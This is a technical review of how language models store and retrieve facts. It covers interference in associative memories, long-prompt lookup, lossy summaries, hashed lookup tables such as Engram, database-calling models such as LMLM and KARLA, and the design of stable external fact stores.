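An associative memory holds many facts in a single grid of numbers. Each fact has a key vector k, which represents the question, and a value vector v, which represents the answer. To store a fact, the software multiplies every number in v by every number in k and adds the resulting grid to the existing one. The memory is therefore a sum over all the facts:

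M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To read fact j, the software multiplies M by that fact's key:

M kⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), summing over every other fact i

If all keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the right value. The rest is interference, in which each of the other values is weighted by the cosine similarity between its key and kⱼ. This is 1 for keys that point in the same direction and 0 for keys at right angles. Zahn and colleagues give the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is a city in France", whose vectors have a similarity of about 0.7. If the memory contains only these two facts, reading the first returns

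M k₁ = v₁ + 0.7v₂

Interference from one similar key leaves the right value with the larger share, but interference from several keys can outweigh it. Suppose the key for Conti's birthplace has a similarity of 0.7 with each of the keys for two other composers, both born in Rome. Reading Conti's key returns one part Florence and 1.4 parts Rome. The software then picks the closest stored answer, which is Rome, even though every fact was entered correctly.

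Zahn and colleagues tested such a memory on artificial facts that all had the form "the [attribute] of [entity]". A small embedding model turned each one into a vector of 384 numbers, and the average similarity between keys was about 0.7. These were the results, averaged over five trials:

| Facts stored | Accuracy | Number of facts recalled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 |
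| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 2 |
| 75 | 1.3% | 1 |

The memory recalled only one or two facts, however many it held. One would expect this if every key returned nearly the same blend, because the same one or two answers would always be closest to it. More varied facts interfered less. Accuracy fell to half at about 20 facts when their average similarity was 0.34, and at five or fewer when it was above 0.6.

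In another test, Zahn and colleagues stored 100 facts and then corrected ten of them. None of the corrections took effect, and only 1.1% of the other facts came back correctly. They blame the corrections for this damage, but a similar memory failed on nearly everything when it held 75 facts, so most of the loss probably happened before the corrections.

The paper concludes that reliable memory needs keys that don't overlap. Embeddings can't provide these because they are trained to place related statements close together. The paper proposes storing facts as external records with hashed keys instead.

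The experiments used a simplified memory that writes each fact once, in a single step, with keys from a separate embedding model. A language model instead adjusts its weights over many passes through the training data and learns its own internal keys. Its feed-forward layers also discard negative matches. Zahn and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to facts learned in pretraining. It is a reason for caution about systems that try to write new facts into shared numbers while running.

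Zahn and Chana later tested Titans, a more sophisticated system of this kind that trains a small memory network as it reads. A small version memorised 10 to 50 facts perfectly, but correctly answered only 0% to 40% of open questions and 45% to 85% of multiple-choice ones. The language models in the encoding tests also sometimes failed to recall facts they had stored.

### Finding a fact in the prompt

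Facts in a prompt avoid some of this interference because the model keeps a separate key and value for every token and combines them only during lookup. Attention also uses softmax, which exaggerates differences between matches. Suppose the right key has a similarity of 1 with the query and all the others have 0.7. If the model multiplies these scores by β before applying softmax, the right entry gets e^(0.3β) times as much weight as each of the others. At β = 8 this ratio is about 11, so the right entry gets only 10% of the total weight among 100 entries. At β = 50 the ratio is about 3.3 million, so the right entry gets 99.8% of the weight even among 7,000.

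Zahn and colleagues tested a modern Hopfield network, a memory with this kind of reading, but only with β up to 8. On facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 97% with 100 facts to 10.5% with 1,000. A trained transformer can learn much sharper matching, so this test is weak evidence of how well a transformer can find facts in its prompt.

Zahn and Chana put between 10 and 10,000 artificial drug facts into a prompt, such as a binding affinity of 47.3 nM between compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for particular values. It scored 99% or 100% at every size up to 7,000 facts, which filled 97.5% of its context window, although they had expected accuracy to fall in prompts too. Prompts slightly larger than that did not fit, so the requests failed.

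Another test used 1,000 facts meant to be easy to confuse, with the same drugs paired with different mutations of the same genes. Key similarity within a gene family was above 0.95, yet Claude got every question right.

Zahn and Chana used only 30 questions for each size from 1,000 facts upwards and 10 to 20 for smaller sizes, repeated with five random seeds. The two scores of 99% each come from a single miss in 150 questions. Even a perfect score on 150 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. By contrast, with 1,000 facts, the older model GPT-4o scored 93% for one seed and 0% for the other four, which they think might reflect a hard limit or a refusal to answer.

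Newer models did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 100% with the full list of facts in the prompt, and Claude Opus scored 95%.

For facts in the prompt, the key is whatever part of the prompt best matches the question. Zahn and Chana named the compound and target directly in their questions and didn't test other wordings. Nineteen harder questions give some idea of what happens when the match is less direct. For one about a measurement of "the drug that inhibits both EGFR and ALK", the model first had to work out which drug that was. With all 500 facts in the prompt, it answered only six of the 19 correctly. These questions require two steps, so they test more than rewording. Results from Atlas, an older model, are more direct evidence. Its answers to different wordings of a question agreed only 79% of the time, even when every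 wording came with the same passages.

Software can update a fact in the prompt by replacing one line. But in a conversation, the new value usually arrives as another message, and the old one stays in the prompt. Zahn and colleagues gave three models a phone number and later a new one, then asked for the current number. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini always gave only the new number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned both, which is accurate but awkward for a program that expects a single value.

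### What a summary loses

When a conversation outgrows the context window, many systems replace the earlier part with a summary. In Zahn and Chana's test, Claude scored 40% on 20 questions when it worked from a summary of 2,000 facts that was about 3,000 characters long. The questions were drawn with one random seed, and the score probably overstates how much the summary kept. Keeping 40% of the list would mean fitting in 800 facts at fewer than four characters each, which is barely enough for a number and leaves no room for the names of the drug and the target.

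They then repeated the experiment with four models and several lengths of summary. The last column below shows what a simple program would score if it kept as many facts as would fit, word for word, and deleted the rest:

| Length of summary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | Deleting the excess facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
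| One half | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| One fifth | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| One tenth | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| One twentieth | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every score is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 questions per test, and GPT-5.4 scored higher with a shorter summary than with a longer one. The individual percentages are therefore unreliable, but the overall loss is far too large to be chance. Zahn and Chana call the loss a property of the architecture, since no short text can hold thousands of unrelated numbers. That explains the bottom rows, but not why three of the four models did worse than simple deletion when they could keep half the text. Those models must have used much of the space for something other than the facts.

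A lost fact doesn't always lead to an explicit miss. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation and had the model summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the decisions survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. With the drug data, Claude had reported when a number was missing. Here it used the usual defaults without indicating that anything was lost, perhaps because a retry limit has a plausible substitute, unlike a binding affinity.

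### Lookup tables inside the network

Some recent models have tables in their weights with addresses that don't depend on the rest of the prompt. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory explicit if it has its own means of storage or retrieval, and implicit if the model can reach it only through its ordinary computation. It classes attention over the prompt as implicit and a design called Engram as explicit.

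Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram to save a model from repeatedly working out familiar phrases. An ordinary transformer can need about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. Engram adds a shortcut at a few layers, which works as follows for each token:

1. The software merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
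2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short sequences.
3. Eight hash functions convert each sequence into eight addresses, each in a different table. Two sequences may share an address in one table but are very unlikely to share all eight.
4. The software fetches the vector at every address and joins them into one long vector.
5. The model compares this vector with the token's internal state, which reflects the earlier text, and decides how much of it to use.

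The last step is a gate. From the fetched vector, the model computes a key k and a value v, and then adds roughly αv to the token's state, where

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the token's state and d is the number of values in it. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the fetched vector doesn't suit the context, α should be close to 0. In examples Cheng and colleagues examined, the gate opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way".

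The hash functions take only tokens as input and use whole numbers, so neither server traffic nor rounding can change the addresses. A server can also fetch the entries before the model reaches the layer that needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory, outside the GPU, and lost at most 2.8% of the speed.

Engram is already in commercial use in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026 and offers through its API. The model has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and uses sequences of two, three and four tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines hashed token sequences with a gate.

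### Do the tables contain facts?

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but 93% on a reading test where the answers were in the prompt. They infer that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the tables.

That goes further than the experiment supports. The model had learned to rely on the tables, so removing them may have stopped it from recognising names whose facts were in other weights. The difference was much smaller between two models trained separately, with the same total size and computation per token. The one with Engram scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, and the one without scored 48.8%. On PopQA, another factual test, they scored 19.4% and 19.2%. The tables evidently took over work that other weights can do almost as well, and added few facts that the model could state.

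### An address for a phrase

Even if an entry does hold a fact, its address belongs to a sequence of tokens. The table below shows which three-token sequences Engram would look up at two points in a question, treating each word as one token and leaving out punctuation:

| Question | Sequence ending at "Conti" | Sequence at the end of the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where was Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born? | francesco bartolomeo conti | bartolomeo conti born |
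| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was a native of which city? | francesco bartolomeo conti | of which city |
| Where was the composer Conti born? | the composer conti | composer conti born |

The first two questions lead to the same entries for the name, which should help the model recognise the same person in both. But they lead to different entries at the end, and no sequence in the second question contains both the name and the relation. The third question leads to different entries even for the name. The rest of the network has to infer that all three ask for (Conti, born in), just as it would without the tables.

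Engram also falls short on the other conditions for a lookup. Its gate depends on the earlier text, so an unrelated sentence can change how much of an entry the model uses. Updates aren't isolated, because sequences share entries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences, so in a table of 16 million entries, roughly the size DeepSeek uses, about 600 possible sequences share each entry. Most of these never occur in real text, but editing an entry to correct one phrase could still affect others. A lookup also never returns a miss, because a sequence that never appeared in training still hashes to some address, and the software fetches whatever vector is there.

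### Letting context choose part of an entry

A fixed address is a drawback when a word has several meanings. "Python" always leads to the same entry, whether the text is about programming or snakes. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) instead gives each token a row of several slots. The token determines the row, and the model reads only some of its slots, for example two out of twelve, depending on the model's internal state.

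Li, Sigal and Liao tested whether the choice of slots follows meaning, using 670 pairs of sentences that shared a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different senses. They compared the slot weights at 144 places in the network, and at 117 of them the weights differed more on average between different senses than between uses of the same sense. This count shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and the researchers note that they haven't shown that the choice of slots makes answers more accurate.

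MoME does part of the prompt-dependent interpretation when it chooses the address. This helps with an ambiguous word like "python", but the same word can then lead to different slots depending on the text before it. Text after the word can't affect the choice, so moving "by the river" from before "bank" to after it might change which slots the model reads. When slots are nearly tied, rounding could also change the choice, as happens with the routers in mixture-of-experts models.

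One optional feature instead gives tokens with similar embeddings, such as "cat" and "cats", the same row. This could make some rewordings share an address, but only when they replace one token with a similar one, so it wouldn't connect "born in" with "a native of".

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, keep the addresses tied to tokens and change the gate. Each entry holds a list of weights for a shared set of component vectors, and the context adjusts every weight separately:

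output = Σⱼ αⱼzⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is a component, zⱼ is its weight in the entry and αⱼ is its gate. Suppose the entry for "the bank" has a weight of 0.8 on a component related to money and 0.6 on one related to rivers. Engram's single gate scales both weights by the same factor, so a setting of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.3. In a passage about loans, FactorEngram could set the gates to 0.9 and 0.1, giving 0.72 and 0.06. Real components don't have such clear labels, because the model learns them in training.

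In a 340-million-parameter model, replacing the separate gates with a single one lowered average accuracy on seven common-sense and reading tests from 49.8% to 48.2%. On the hardest of three tests of finding a detail in a long prompt, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 9.4%. With 1 billion parameters, FactorEngram and Engram both averaged 55.8% on the common-sense and reading tests, but FactorEngram still scored much higher on the long prompts. None of these tests asked the same factual question in several wordings, so any effect on paraphrase consistency is unknown.

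Lngram comes closest, among the Engram variants that Yang and colleagues list, to giving two wordings of a question the same address. It converts the model's internal states into discrete symbols and uses sequences of those symbols as keys, so different words could lead to the same entry. But the network must first produce the same symbols for both wordings, which the table can't guarantee.

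## Do external fact stores give stable answers?

Once an external fact store has the right key, the wording of the question can't affect what it returns. But a system that answers ordinary questions must also turn each question into a key and each record into a reply, and either step can make its answers vary.

### One question in four steps

Suppose a store contains Conti's birthplace and a user asks, "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was a native of which city?" The system that Zahn and Chana built would answer in four steps:

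1. Claude Haiku, a small language model, parses the question into an entity and an attribute, such as (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, birthplace).
2. Ordinary code forms the key. It puts both parts into a standard form, joins them and hashes the result to get an address.
3. The database fetches the record at that address, which contains "Florence". If there is no record, it returns "not found".
4. Claude Sonnet, a larger model, receives the question and the record and words the answer.

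Only the fetch is a strict lookup. Forming the key is just as repeatable, but the code can only hash the words that the parser supplies. If the record's key contains "birthplace", four wordings might lead to these results:

| Question | Parsed attribute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where was Conti born? | birthplace | Florence |
| What is Conti's birthplace? | birthplace | Florence |
| Conti was a native of which city? | city_of_birth | not found |
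| Where was Conti from? | residence | Vienna |

The key with "city_of_birth" matches no record, and the user can at least see that the lookup failed. The key with "residence" does more harm because it matches a real record about something else, and the reply looks as trustworthy as a correct one.

In Zahn and Chana's tests of the parser, Haiku got every pair right for clean questions and for facts from clinical abstracts, chat messages or text full of pronouns. Its accuracy fell to 80% with non-standard phrasing. In their example, a user asks for the "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR", but the stored attribute has the form "Ki for EGFR inhibition". (Ki measures how strongly a drug blocks a protein.) The resulting key matches nothing, so the lookup fails even though the database contains the fact.

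Even a parser that is right 95% of the time can leave many questions unstable. If its errors are independent, the chance that ten phrasings of a question all reach the right record is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

At Haiku's 80% accuracy on individual phrasings, the chance of the parser getting all ten right would be about 11%. Raising that chance to 95% would require 99.5% accuracy on individual phrasings.

Real errors probably cluster on certain questions, which changes the result. If the parser always failed on the same 5% of questions, it would get the other 95% right in all ten phrasings. If no question had more than one error, the parser would fail on one phrasing of half the questions. An average of 95% can therefore mean that anywhere from 50% to 95% of questions are fully stable, so a tester has to measure stability directly.

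### Who names the attributes?

In many systems, a language model also fills the store by extracting facts from documents or conversations. It has to name each attribute, and the parser later has to choose the same name.

To see how well models do this, Zahn and colleagues gave three of them ten statements at temperature zero and checked whether the attribute names they produced matched the expected ones:

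| Model | One statement per request | All ten in one request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 40–70%, although the lowest figure in these results is 50%. Each of the ten statements counts for ten percentage points, so the differences between the models mean little.

The researchers expected "birth_place", but Claude wrote "was_born_in", GPT-5.2 wrote "place_of_birth" and GPT-4o-mini wrote "born_in". All of these names are sensible, but the test measures agreement with a chosen list, so a model that wrote "was_born_in" every time would fail it despite being perfectly consistent. A lookup also depends on matching the names in the store. A company that filled its store with one model and parsed questions with another could get misses even if neither model ever varied.

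Errors in writing and reading also compound. If a model uses the standard name 70% of the time when it stores a fact, and a parser independently does the same 70% of the time when it reads a question, both use it only 49% of the time. A few of the remaining cases will still match because both happen to use the same non-standard name.

The obvious remedy is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of attribute names that the model must choose from. Zahn and colleagues claim 100% consistency for their design because it uses such a list. That figure follows from the rule that each attribute has only one permitted name, but the model could still choose the wrong name.

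### Exact keys and search by meaning

Zahn and colleagues call their records Knowledge Objects. Each one contains a subject, a predicate, an object, an identifier hashed from the subject and predicate, and details such as its source, date and previous version. Each record has its own address, so it avoids the interference that ruins memories stored in shared numbers.

A system can also search these records without forming a key. It turns the question and every record into embeddings and fetches the record whose embedding is closest to the question's. Zahn and colleagues compared the two methods on facts from Wikipedia:

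| Facts stored | Exact key | Embedding search, top result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 16,309 | 100% | 45.7% |

The methods had different tasks. The embedding search started from a question in ordinary English, while the exact-key method was given the correct subject and predicate, so its 100% score shows only that a hash table works. A complete system would also fail on every question that its parser got wrong. Zahn and colleagues were testing their own proposal, and they acknowledge that testing it with cleanly structured facts gives an upper bound on its performance.

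The 45.7% also understates what a search-based system could do, because it counts only the top result. The right record was among the top five 77.6% of the time and among the top ten 87.8% of the time. A language model could choose from those records, but the choice would again depend on how the model reads the whole prompt. Storing facts as short triples greatly improved the search. With the original Wikipedia sentences in the store instead, the top result was right only 4.1% of the time.

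Search has the most trouble with records that are nearly identical. Zahn and Chana built a set of 40 documents in ten groups, with an average similarity of 0.977 within each group. One group had statements about the concentration of the drug erlotinib needed to inhibit the protein EGFR, which was 10 nM in a 2019 phase 1 trial, 20 nM in a 2020 phase 2 trial and 50 nM in a 2021 phase 3 trial. Changing a few digits in a statement barely changes its embedding, so the search could find the right group but ranked the correct document first only 20% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four documents.

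An exact key solves this problem only if it includes whatever distinguishes the records. The key (erlotinib, amount needed to inhibit EGFR) matches all three trials, so it also needs the year or phase. Zahn and Chana instead measured how similar the search results were to one another. When the average similarity exceeded 0.85, the software raised the score of documents that shared key terms with the question, and accuracy rose to 100%.

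Ordinary search does well when records are easier to tell apart. On the main collection of artificial drug facts, a system that searched by embedding and gave Claude the top five results answered every test question correctly, even with 10,000 facts in the store.

### Teaching a model to call a database

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every next token, including "Florence" in "Conti was born in Florence", which encourages it to memorise facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up such facts instead. The models are called LMLMs, short for "large memory language models" or, in another version of the title, "limited memory language models".

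The researchers had GPT-4o mark facts in 1,000 documents, then used its work to train smaller models that marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million records and a training text that contained calls to it. In simplified form, a sentence might read "Conti was born in [look up: Conti, birthplace → Florence]". The training penalty leaves out the retrieved value:

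penalty = −Σₜ mₜ log p(token t, given the earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for tokens that the database returned and 1 for all others. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting "Florence", but the model still has to learn when to call the database and what to request.

Zhao and colleagues compared models with 382 million parameters on two tests. FactScore measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports. In T-REx, a part of LAMA, the model completes factual sentences.

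| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM with its database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With the database, a small model performed almost as well as one about 18 times its size. However, the LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences without its database, so training did not keep all facts out of the weights. A slightly smaller model scored higher on T-REx with four Wikipedia articles in its prompt (75.8%) than with database calls (58.7%).

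The design does best at deleting facts. Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a test with questions about 200 invented authors, and removed the database entries for 5% of the data. The model's answers then did not differ significantly, in a statistical test, from those of a model that had never received the deleted facts. Its answers about the other authors were as good as before, whereas methods that changed the weights also damaged related knowledge. Invented authors make deletion easier, because the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

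An LMLM, though, searches by similarity rather than by exact key. It converts each call into an embedding and takes the closest stored key, rejecting any match with a similarity below 0.6. This lets "birthplace" find "place of birth", but it can also return the wrong record. When Zahn and colleagues used the same embedding model on facts that shared a template, the average similarity between different facts was about 0.7, above the cutoff. For facts from Wikipedia, the average was about 0.1, so the cutoff would reject most wrong records. But if somebody deleted Conti's birthplace, the search could return a closely related record instead of a miss.

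### Using a knowledge base that already exists

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses existing Qwen3 models and YAGO, an existing knowledge base of 109 million facts. It adds one special token to the model's vocabulary for each of 99 relations. To look up Conti's birthplace, the model writes the birthplace token followed by his name. Software uses an embedding search to find ten candidate entities in YAGO, then a small language model to choose among them. The software inserts the value it finds into the text, or a failure marker if it finds none.

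GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from YAGO's facts, with lookups in place. The training penalty excluded the returned values, as in an LMLM. In one out of ten lookups, the researchers replaced the value with the failure marker so that the model would learn how to continue after a miss.

On new paragraphs of this kind, the models chose the right subject over 99% of the time, but chose both the right subject and the right relation only 87% to 91% of the time. Most errors therefore came from choosing the wrong relation. On a biomedical knowledge base with only 18 relations, both were right 92% to 97% of the time.

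The researchers also tested the models on obscure facts from PopQA. These are the results for the version with 4 billion parameters:

| Set-up | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3 | 23.4% |
| Original Qwen3 with YAGO's facts about the entity in the prompt | 56.2% |
| KARLA | 80.9% |
| KARLA when every lookup fails | 24.7% |

The last row shows that KARLA's advantage came from the database. But the test made lookups easier than they would be for ordinary users. The researchers replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia titles and turned the questions into sentences to complete. KARLA also received a short description of each entity, and its score fell to 67.0% without these descriptions.

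Crespin and colleagues then tested whether the answers would change when the store changed. They took 400 entities and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without further training. The original model with the new facts in its prompt did so 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% of the time for the most popular quarter of entities. In some cases, its answer came from what it had learned in training instead of from the prompt. KARLA reduces this risk by inserting the value from the store directly into the text.

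When a relation has several values, such as the awards a singer has won, KARLA picks one at random. This suits a biography, where any award will do, but it means an identical question can get different answers from an unchanged store, which a strict lookup could not allow. Returning all the values in a fixed order would solve the problem.

Neither study reports how often several wordings of the same question got the same answer. Their results show that a model can learn to use a database and that its answers change when the database changes, but not that it answers paraphrases consistently.

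### Does rewording confuse the reader of a memory?

Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested rewording more directly in *Knowing the Store*, a study of AI assistants' memories. If a user plans a hike and later cancels it, an assistant asked what to pack should detect that its memory contains a cancelled plan. They gave language models a summary of a store, with attribute names and record counts but no values, and asked whether the store held outdated information relevant to a question.

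The test put each of 148 questions to three versions of a store, so that the wording alone could not reveal the answer. The score is the chance that a store with a relevant outdated record gets a higher rating than one without, and guessing scores 0.50. For comparison, a simple program rated each store by how similar the question's embedding was to the embeddings of the attribute names.

For 115 pairs, the researchers reworded the questions to share no content words with the attribute names, so a program that matched words could only guess. The embedding program's score dropped by only 0.02. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped more and fell below it, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.04 higher than the embedding program.

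Embeddings can therefore connect an unfamiliar phrase to the right attribute, at least when there are few to choose from. The lists of names for outdated records averaged 2.6 entries. When the researchers padded them to 60 entries, the embedding program's score on the listed records fell from 0.92 to 0.74. The scores of Luna and a related model, Sol, fell by only 0.06 to 0.07, though three other models' scores fell along with the program's. A store with hundreds of attributes would probably need a strong model to interpret questions.

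None of the readers could make up for a badly kept store. The first summaries were based on correct information about which records were outdated. When the researchers instead used marks made by a memory system called FR-Bank, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Haiku's from 0.82 to 0.71 and the embedding program's from 0.75 to 0.59. One reason is that memories contain copies. Of the 272 outdated lines the researchers audited, 187 were under a different attribute from the marked copy.

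These results come from artificial users, and the scores measure judgments about the store. Mullick and Tüzün did not show whether better judgments lead to better answers.

### Should a model take part in reading?

Ganesan (2026) argues in *WorldDB* that a memory system should never call a language model while reading from its store. One reason is speed. If each call takes 200 milliseconds, a search with several steps soon exceeds a half-second target. The other is that a model's output can vary, which would silently break rules that assume the same input always has the same effect. In WorldDB, models extract facts when new text arrives and word the final answer, but ordinary software searches the store.

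This makes the search repeatable, but it still depends on how the question is phrased. WorldDB combines a word search, an embedding search and a search for stored entity names that appear in the question. "Where was the composer Conti born?" does not contain the name "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti", so the name search would miss a record stored under it. The word and embedding searches also take the user's wording as input.

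The model that words the answer still affects accuracy. When Ganesan replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.7 in this role and changed nothing else, accuracy on 500 questions about long conversations rose from 94.4% to 95.6%, a net gain of six questions.

Ganesan's argument for removing the model from the read is convincing when another program supplies the key. But when a person asks in ordinary language, the model is the component best able to recognise that two phrasings mean the same thing. A sensible compromise is to have a model choose the key before the read begins, record its choice, and use ordinary code for the read itself.

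### What a stable store needs

First, every entity and attribute needs a canonical key, a single identifier that the software uses to write and read records. KARLA's relation tokens enforce this, because the model has no token for a relation outside the list. When Crespin and colleagues let the models write relation names as ordinary text, 4% to 11% of lookups used a name missing from the knowledge base. Canonical keys also prevent some of the scattered copies that Mullick and Tüzün found, since a correction can reach only the records that share its key.

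People will go on using other names, so the system needs alias tables that map them to the canonical ones:

| Canonical attribute | Accepted aliases |
| --- | --- |
| place_of_birth | birthplace, birth_place, city_of_birth, born_in, was_born_in |
| place_of_residence | residence, home_city, lives_in |

"Where was Conti from?" fits either row, so the system should ask what the user means. Entities also need aliases. WorldDB first looks for an exact name or alias, then for similar spellings, sounds (such as "Phillip" and "Filip") and embeddings. It records a match as a proposal and merges the two entities only after a person or a program in charge accepts it. This approval step is worthwhile because a wrong alias would give every user who relied on it the same wrong record.

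Records also need versions. WorldDB stores both the period when a fact is true and the time when the system recorded it. If a company appoints a new chief executive on Tuesday and a curator enters the change on Thursday, the store can later give the right name for Wednesday and show why it gave the old name that day. Keeping only the newest record isn't enough. In Mullick and Tüzün's test, a rule that fetched the newest record for each attribute found none of the 26 relevant records that users had withdrawn, such as a cancelled plan.

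When a lookup misses, meaning it returns no value, the system should stop instead of letting the model answer. KARLA lets the model continue from its weights, and when every lookup failed, the four models answered only 18% to 27% of the PopQA questions correctly. A system that allows this should at least label the answers that come from the weights. It should also distinguish between a question it couldn't parse, a key with no record, and a record stating that no value exists, as Wikidata's does for Turing's spouse. Search by meaning makes misses harder to detect, because there is always a closest record. Zahn and colleagues tried a similarity cutoff of 0.75, but it rejected some correct matches.

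Each time the model parses a question, the system should log the question, the chosen key and the version of the record it fetched. If the same question comes back, the system can reuse the saved key without calling the model again. This is safer than saving the whole answer because a correction to the record takes effect immediately.

The developers need to test the complete system across paraphrases. They could write ten wordings of the question for each fact, then count how often all ten produce the right key, how often all ten produce the right answer, and how often a failure returns no record instead of the wrong one. The tests should include similar entities and questions with no matching record. The developers should repeat the tests whenever they change the parser, the vocabulary or the model that words the answers.

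### What the stability costs

Zahn and Chana estimate that such a system costs about $0.002 per question, regardless of the store's size, compared with $0.57 when Claude reads 7,000 facts in its prompt. Extracting facts from text costs about $0.36 per thousand. These estimates leave out the human work of choosing and checking the store's contents.

Coverage is a harder limit. YAGO describes 49 million entities but has only about 110 relations, so many ordinary questions have no matching relation. Adding a relation to KARLA requires more training. The models chose almost no keys correctly with 100 or fewer examples per relation, and needed about 500 before accuracy rose sharply.

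A fixed vocabulary also requires somebody to anticipate what users will say. Zahn and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns a user prefers dark mode. It could store this under "ui_preference", "display_mode" or "dark_mode_enabled". If the list has no suitable name, the assistant must either discard the fact or invent a name, and inventing names brings back the original problem of inconsistent names.

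Some questions need several records. With all the facts in its prompt, Claude had answered six of the 19 two-step drug questions correctly. Zahn and Chana's system answered 15, and failed on the other four because it did not split the question correctly into two lookups.

Other questions fit no record, so Zahn and colleagues use a small classifier to send factual questions to the store and open-ended ones to the language model. Their classifiers were right 95% to 98% of the time on ordinary examples, but only 83% of the time on questions that mixed the two, such as one asking for a creative way to remember the capital of France. If the classifier mistakenly sends a factual question to the language model, the answer comes from the model's weights even if the store has the right record.
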